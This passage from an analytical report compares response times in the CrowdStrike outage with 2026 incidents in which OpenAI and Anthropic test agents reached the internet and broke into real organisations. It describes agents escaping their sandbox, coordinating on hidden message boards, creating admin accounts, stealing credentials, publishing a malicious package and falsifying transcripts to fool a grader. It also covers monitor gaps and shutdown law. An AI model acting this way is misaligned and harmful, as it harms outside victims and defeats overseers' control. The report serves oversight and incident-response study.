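Recovery times varied widely across hospital services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* scanned hospitals' online systems for services that stopped responding after the update. It found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with usable data. About 58% of the services timed were back within six hours, while 8% were out for more than 48 hours. External scans cannot detect a crashed computer on a ward, so these figures probably describe servers better than the computers nurses use.

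Airlines varied even more. American Airlines had largely recovered by the evening of 19 July and cancelled only 51 flights on its main network the next day, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. United said in a later lawsuit that it cancelled more than 1,600 flights, about 12% of its schedule. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and delayed another 10,000.

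Delta's explanation was that 60% of its most important applications, including its backup systems, ran on Windows, and that its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, more than at any other airline. A backup is of little use in this kind of emergency if it runs the same software as the main system.

### Who was to blame

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It says the outage cost it $550 million but saved it $50 million on fuel. It mainly argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*). The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim and a narrowed fraud claim.

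CrowdStrike replies that Delta made its own disruption worse. In its own suit, described by ASIS International, it points out that other major airlines were close to normal by the next day. It also relies on its contract with Delta, which limits what CrowdStrike has to pay. Its lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions of dollars".

Delta and CrowdStrike each have a good point. CrowdStrike's own technical analysis supports Delta on testing. The sensor crashed as soon as Windows reported the next event of the relevant kind, so a trial on one ordinary machine would very probably have exposed the fault. But American received the same update and was flying nearly normally a day later, so how long Delta's disruption lasted probably depended a lot on how Delta had built its systems. Even so, whether Delta should bear the cost depends partly on the contract.

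No court has yet settled the question. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described the Delta case as still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. It also recorded $18.1 million in outage-related expenses that quarter, after insurance. On 20 May 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a case that passengers had brought directly against CrowdStrike, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) still listed such suits as pending the following month.

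The US Transportation Department investigated why Delta recovered so slowly and how it treated its passengers. It closed the case without penalties in November 2025, but this became public only in June 2026 (Shepardson, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, 2026). Insurance claims are also still in dispute. In July 2026, United sued one of its insurers over $5 million of a covered loss of about $114 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026).

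### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

By early August 2024 CrowdStrike had extended staged release to its rule files. Each new rule now goes to a small group of customers first, and CrowdStrike watches the results before sending it to a larger group. If a rule causes problems, CrowdStrike can roll it back before most customers have it. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, whereas it previously relied on testing the first of each type. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

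CrowdStrike could withdraw the update quickly because it did not have to understand the fault first. Repairing the fault took longer. On 25 July the company added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, so a similar mistake in these rules should no longer crash the machine. Older versions of the sensor did not all have the check until about 9 August, and CrowdStrike scheduled the full correction of its automatic checker for 19 August, a month after the outage.

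In November 2024 Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a Windows computer that cannot start connect to Microsoft from a separate recovery system and download a fix. Microsoft has also been working with security companies on ways to run more of their software outside the kernel, where an error would be less likely to crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike supports this but argued in 2024 that Windows still needed much more work before a security product could run entirely outside the kernel.

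### The risk in a fast stop

CrowdStrike could stop the update in 78 minutes because it could reach all its customers' machines at once, which is also why the update did so much damage. A central switch for stopping AI agents carries the same risk, because a faulty or mistaken stop command could shut down hospital systems along with the agents, everywhere at the same time.

There may be no time to roll out a stop command in stages during an emergency, so operators should test it on a few systems beforehand and check that they can restart them. They also need another way to reach the machines if the usual one fails. In October 2021, a faulty change at Facebook made the company's own domain name servers unreachable, which worsened the outage. Even a fast rollback of a security update or an AI model does not repair the damage the faulty version has already done.

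### The three times

CrowdStrike noticed the faulty update and withdrew it within 78 minutes of releasing it. Its published timeline lists nothing between the release and the withdrawal, so it isn't clear how long CrowdStrike took to notice the fault and how long it then took to stop the update.

The repair took about 10 days and 19 hours, if the end point is when 99% of sensors were back online. Some machines probably took longer, but they can't be distinguished from normal weekly variation in CrowdStrike's figures.

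## How long it took to notice and stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test reached the internet, which the company had meant to prevent. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face drove the agents out of its systems on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents got online. Staff began shutting down the test five and a half hours later, so nearly all of the delay came from not realising that the agents needed to be stopped.

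Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped from the lab. One difference for responders was that OpenAI could stop its agents without outside help because their models ran on its own computers, whereas nobody could switch off the Morris worm centrally.

The main record of the response is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, whose key findings CrowdStrike helped to validate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope. The response times therefore come mainly from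 OpenAI's own account.

### Three warnings before the break-in

Agents first accessed the internet on 26 May, during work on new research models. By then, agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service from which they downloaded software. An internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. Almost six weeks later, the leaders who handled the next serious incident did not know that the message board existed.

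On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and they kept using them until early July.

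One likely reason for this advice is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack could look like the test working as intended. Staff at the MIT Media Lab had misread the Morris worm in a similar way.

The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes, and at 19:50 UTC they opened a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online,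 an agent reached the internet again.

Staff responded quickly and competently by the standards of an ordinary intrusion. They closed the hole, replaced the damaged system and told the supplier about the flaw. These steps would have worked against a worm like WannaCry, which could use only the methods built into it. But the agents looked for another way out and found one within a day of the restart. The rebuild had also erased their message board, though only as a side effect, so they set up a new one.

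Information failed to reach the people who needed it inside OpenAI, much as it had between universities in 1988. Staff who investigated the alert of 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response. If those leaders had known, they might have asked why agents were cooperating at all before they allowed the tests to restart.

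It is less clear that a stop on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused the tests in early July but gained only about two days, because it restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing. An earlier stop would have helped only if staff had used the time to find that out. OpenAI accepts that it missed something. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" done so.

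### Eleven days without an effective alarm

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not detect the intrusion while it was under way.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have detected the incident. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI used other AI models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. It monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the tests in which the incident happened. For those tests, it had also removed some of the safeguards it applies to released models, to measure what the models could do without them.

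OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by 10 July, about nine days before the alert that eventually led to a stop.

The claim is plausible, since the agents often described their actions in plain words, but there are two reasons to discount it a little. First, OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, which gave them an advantage they would not have against a new kind of misbehaviour. Second, an alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and the people who investigated the 27 June alert understood a good deal of it but let the run continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

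### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents first obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's live servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The intrusion lasted 57 hours and 36 minutes.

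Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 July onwards, including preparations on other companies' systems. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, the busiest day, an average of one every eleven seconds.

Most of these actions achieved nothing, which made the successful ones hard to see. Extracts reprinted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe how staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from different systems while the agents kept trying new routes. The training organisation SANS similarly notes that each of the agents' early probes was too minor to trigger an escalation. Security staff set escalation thresholds to avoid being overwhelmed by false alarms. A human attacker with limited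 patience would leave fewer weak signals, but might also run out of time before finding a way in.

Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits the company's own AI with discovering the breach. Its language models, used to sort security alerts, revealed the breach by connecting several of them. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not given high enough priority and nobody put them together in time. Both accounts can be true, since the AI may have connected the alerts correctly but two days late.

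The announcement, published on Thursday 16 July, says that Hugging Face detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That points to Monday the 13th. If so, the company contained the intrusion less than a day after recognizing it. It later made sure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had been part of the problem. OpenAI's alerts also came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sundays 5 and 19 July.

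Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents stopped early on Sunday 12 July, when two large batches of test runs ended, but could not establish why. The security team therefore probably faced fewer agents on Monday than it would have on Saturday.

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials it knew of and reported the attack to the police. The agents had read five datasets related to cybersecurity tests, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

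But Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own systems. It had no access to the computers they ran on and did not know who operated them. Between 13 and 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of part of it.

### How the two companies found that they had the same case

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the attack had exposed any of its data. Neither company seems to have suspected that OpenAI was the source of the attack.

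OpenAI's alert two days later concerned unusual activity inside its own network, so it did not reveal the connection either. On 20 July, OpenAI staff searched files that the agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to revoke these, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

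Two further clues from Hugging Face's investigation confirmed the match: the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Hugging Face may therefore have had evidence pointing to OpenAI when the companies spoke on the 17th, though it may not yet have found the network name or recognised it as OpenAI's.

The attacker remained unidentified for about a week after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, which matches a Reuters report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. The delay mattered because only OpenAI could stop the agents. If Hugging Face had been able to trace them on 13 July, a phone call might have ended the tests six days earlier.

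OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, one day after making the connection. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the company learned about the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The shutdown then went in stages:

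| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity | 0 |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Staff delete an administrator account that an agent created during the response | 12 hours 52 minutes |
| By 20 July | OpenAI has blocked all new ExploitGym runs | Less than 36 hours |
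| By 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the model family are shut down | About 4 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | About 6 days |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family | About 10 days |

OpenAI says it stopped the runs shortly after investigating the alert, so it probably spent most of the five and a half hours working out what was happening. CrowdStrike, by contrast, withdrew its update without waiting for a diagnosis.

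At 14:43 the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying servers, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs, one of the agents solved its original task.

Some of these agents used a different experimental model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with the help of keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems, so switching off the first model on 13 July would not have been enough on its own.

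The shutdown began at 17:37, but OpenAI does not say when the last active run ended. Within several hours, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. On 20 July they also stopped all agents in that research environment from making outside connections. The harm was probably contained sometime that day.

It took longer to find every copy of the model. Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, and different teams may be running several of them. Every workload was reported off by 23 July, but OpenAI still had something to stop on the 25th, most likely because the report covered only the workloads that staff knew about. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, but the next day staff found another checkpoint from the same family, which had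 been receiving little traffic.

This took ten days even though conditions were close to ideal, which is worrying. As far as is known, all the copies were on systems that OpenAI controlled, its executives wanted them turned off, and no law or contract prevented this. A search based on activity is also most likely to miss a checkpoint with little traffic.

OpenAI also continued to identify victims. By 28 July it had found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had used four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other tests had used a few more. It was still notifying the owners. Hugging Face was the only outside company whose platform OpenAI found to be compromised.

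Restarting normal work took even longer. OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Investigating with AI, and being refused

While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face staff recovered logs of more than 17,000 events from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. There were too many events to review by hand in a reasonable time, so staff used AI models to reconstruct the order of events, decode disguised messages and list the credentials that the agents had touched. Hugging Face says that this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

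Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis, which required submitting thousands of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's, and noze names them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

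The refusals probably did not prolong the break-in, since the analysis relied on logs recovered during the effort to end it. But a slow analysis can leave stolen credentials valid for longer. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, and Hugging Face identified the rest once it could decode the agents' messages.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It does not conclude that providers should remove the safeguards, which also stop real attackers. Defenders can instead ask the provider for an exemption, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident. SANS considers an exemption process no substitute for a tested model. That seems right if defenders have to make the request during an emergency, when every approval takes time. Approving known security teams in advance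 would avoid most of that wait and suit smaller organisations that lack the hardware to run a large model.

AI analysis also has weaknesses. According to SANS, the agents' logs were full of musings and test code that looked like malicious software, so investigators could easily end up investigating attacks that never happened. Some records were also false, because the agents wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and worked out how to make one command appear in place of another. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

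The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing. They had to rely heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they caution that their data missed a small part of the activity. A fast first reconstruction is good enough for deciding what to shut down, but it is a weaker basis for declaring that nothing remains.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

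OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened there, and it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Thursday 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began to search the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. It found signs of internet access that day and immediately stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

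The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which involved the outside testing company Irregular, had left the connection open. Neither company knew until the search. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on Monday 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. It reached two of the victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. OpenAI was quicker and informed Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in.

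Stopping the tests within a day was a good response, but it shows little about how fast Anthropic could stop an attack in progress, because the runs that had caused the harm were already over. In one of them, the model had ended its own attack after concluding that the target was real. In another, it had continued attacking even after concluding that its target was real.

In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's network. But Anthropic did not learn what its model had done until it searched its own records.

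Anthropic's search also missed a set of test runs with internet access, which the company discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

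It then widened the search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases shows that the method can detect incidents like them, but it is weaker evidence that the method would detect incidents that look different in a transcript.

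Outside events prompted both of Anthropic's discoveries, first OpenAI's announcement and then METR's review. In the ordinary intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, organisations found the first evidence themselves about half the time. The AI incidents are too few for a fair comparison, but they suggest that developers cannot yet count on noticing when their own agents attack someone else. Attacks may be especially easy to miss in test environments, because staff expect to see them there.

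Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The three times

OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice, from when the agents regained internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July. Counting from their first internet access on 26 May, it took almost 54 days, although staff had seen parts of the problem during that time.

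OpenAI began to stop the agents 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Staff must have spent some of that time deciding whether the alert was serious, which counts as noticing. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion within 57 hours and 36 minutes of the first theft of data from its servers. Anthropic halted its tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, roughly three months after the earliest incident it then knew of.

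OpenAI found the last known checkpoint of the model family ten days after the alert. Anthropic reported the results of its wider search on 9 September, almost seven weeks after it stopped its tests.

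## Deciding to stop an AI system and having the authority to order it

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to stop its agents on 19 July 2026, but its staff took five and a half hours after the alert to begin. A stop can take longer if the people who see the problem aren't allowed to act, or if a government has to order a company to act.

### Who may stop a test or a product

An on-call engineer can often end a test because doing so mostly inconveniences colleagues. Withdrawing a product cuts off paying customers, so senior executives usually make that decision.

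At OpenAI, staff on call for severe alerts may end the experiment concerned. Questions about the most capable models are handled at a higher level. OpenAI describes a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses these models and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety independently. When the company published its technical report in late August, it was still working out who has authority when a model misbehaves, and planned to specify who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Restarting deserves as much care as stopping, since OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July and agents reached the internet again the next day.

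### Why people hesitate

Early evidence is usually ambiguous, as it was on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a test that was supposed to involve hacking. Even with better evidence, people put off drastic decisions. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives examples from outside AI. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold. In 2022, NASA left a moon rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time the forecast was clear, it was too late to move the rocket.

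Shutting down an AI system definitely hurts shareholders, employees and customers, while the benefit is an uncertain reduction in risk, spread over everyone else. A successful stop also leaves little proof that it was necessary. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch, nobody would have seen an explosion, and critics could have called the delay a waste of money.

The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. One reader objected that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason for dismissing him. This is a good objection, and it applies to AI systems too, because a formal right to stop something is much less effective if the people affected can't see why they should accept the decision.

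Some hesitation is reasonable. Suppose an alarm is real with probability *p*. Stopping prevents harm *H* if the alarm is real and wastes an amount *C* if it is false. Stopping is then worthwhile if *p*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If an unnecessary pause in a test costs $100,000 and a real attack would do $10 million of damage, staff should pause whenever they think the chance of an attack is above about 1%. For a product that hospitals rely on, a mistaken shutdown might do as much harm as the misbehaviour. The threshold would then be 50%, so evidence that justifies stopping the test might not justify stopping the product.

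The person deciding whether to stop an AI system may be weighing different consequences from those the public faces. Colleagues will blame an engineer who halts an expensive run over a false alarm, while most of the harm from a missed attack may fall on strangers. In that case, the engineer will wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure tries to correct for this by making a pause the default. OpenAI describes four steps:

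1. AI monitors examine agents' written reasoning and actions, and flag anything worrying.
2. The system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do this within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
3. Staff who are paged may end the experiment immediately. If they cannot establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
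4. If nobody answers within a short time, software will end the test automatically. OpenAI was still building this in August and has not given the time limit.

The company is also developing tools to halt all tests or all agents of a given type across all its systems. On 2 September it told two members of Congress that its engineers were working on automated shutdown. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company eventually aims to have a fully autonomous procedure for severe cases.

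If OpenAI meets its notification goal, the decision to pause comes at most an hour after the first flag. On 19 July that would have meant pausing by 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the company's secrets and more than four and a half hours before staff began to stop them.

The rule tells staff to pause unless the alarm is false, but the alarm of 27 June was accurate. Staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing and thought it was acceptable. Under the new rule, someone might make the same judgement and record a false positive. OpenAI plans to close this gap with a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, which is probably as important as the 30 minutes. The list will include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past security boundaries.

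According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic's monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up a risky action and alert staff, but the company has concentrated on testing whether the monitors notice sabotage rather than on shutting systems down automatically. Axios mentions no deadline by which Anthropic's staff must decide. Holding up one action is a useful intermediate step because it causes little disruption and gives people time to think.

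Any rule that starts with an alert, such as a 30-minute deadline, also does nothing about attacks that never trigger one. Anthropic tested its monitors against 40 simulated attacks, running each attack ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten of their runs, and the monitors caught only eight of the 40 every time. These results come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so its current monitors may be better.

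### What governments can demand, and by when

A government might have the power to demand a report, investigate, restrict a model's sale or order an immediate halt. Only an order to halt would directly stop an attack in progress, and governments have developed this power the least.

| Power | Example | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a report | California's SB 53 | 15 days |
| Demand a report | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
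| Demand a report | EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| Investigate | EU AI Act | Set case by case |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | EU AI Act | Set case by case |
| Order an immediate halt | AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | No fixed number of hours |

California shortens its limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's wording comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which also requires companies to report possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Companies should send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act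 has separate deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

All of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, and none requires it to stop the system. For eleven and a half days in July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were on the internet, so no deadline would have started. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. A company could meet either deadline while its agents were still attacking someone. The reports are still useful because they let officials warn other possible victims and find out what went wrong.

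The law may not have required a report. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the break-in counted as a critical safety incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. California's definition, for example, covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury.

A deadline that sets no specific time limit is also hard to enforce. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when it was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the delay was "undue".

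Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer, and their requests have produced even less. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing from OpenAI on 31 July, ten days after the company disclosed the break-in. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar published letters in which Casar complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided the information he had asked for, and set a new deadline of 15 September.

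### How long the EU took to respond

The EU has more formal authority over general-purpose AI models than the US federal government does, so its response to the July incidents is a useful test of how fast a regulator acts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the break-in | 0 |
| 31 July | The Commission confirms that it is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic | 10 |
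| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| By 14 October | The Commission has sent both companies formal questions | 72 to 85 |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing their answers | 138 |

An official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The companies also voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's formal questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers about loss-of-control incidents.

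A formal investigation could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission then finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

Some of this delay is excusable. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days, and by the time they took effect OpenAI had shut the models down, so the emergency was over. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people when its powers began. An inquiry into what went wrong should also take longer than a decision to stop something dangerous.

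The uncertainty about whether the AI Act applies is more worrying. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-in might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the attack, than for the unreleased model that carried out most of it. Lawyers can argue about this for months after an incident, but a company that did not want to stop its system could use the same argument to delay while an incident was under way.

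Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. That would protect European customers, but it would not necessarily stop the model from running on its developer's computers in California.

### Emergency powers in the US, Britain and China

The AI Kill Switch Act is the US bill that comes closest to an emergency stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The text is dated 13 July, so they did not write it in response to the disclosure.

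The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. It would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out the order, and the government would then check by audit or inspection.

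These provisions would remove one serious cause of delay, because a company could not postpone a shutdown simply by appealing. But the bill has three weaknesses. The Secretary could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred", which may be too late to stop a fast attack. Consulting two other officials could take hours unless they had agreed on a procedure beforehand. And the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered OpenAI's agents in July. A government lawyer could argue that agents inside another company's servers are no longer in a test, but the bill should settle this before an emergency.

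The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A small group running a copy of a powerful model would be exempt, however dangerous the copy was.

Three newer proposals would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, although most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Approval before release does not help with a model that starts misbehaving during tests or after release.

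None of these is law. Senator John Kennedy was also planning a kill switch bill in September, but Congress had no timetable for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In the meantime, officials would have to rely on powers that legislators created for other purposes. In the US, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is doubtful whether that covers a data centre, and a company might well challenge such an order in court.

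Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. It lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can take effect before Parliament votes, but Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers could probably use these powers to order a shutdown if they were convinced the danger was serious enough and existing law was inadequate. They did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests they would hesitate.

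China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to order a company to suspend a service. Like the EU's Act, they exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. China can probably act faster than the US once its leaders agree, as its quick blocking of Conficker's domain names suggests, but its officials would not necessarily recognise the problem sooner.

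### When the system runs in another country

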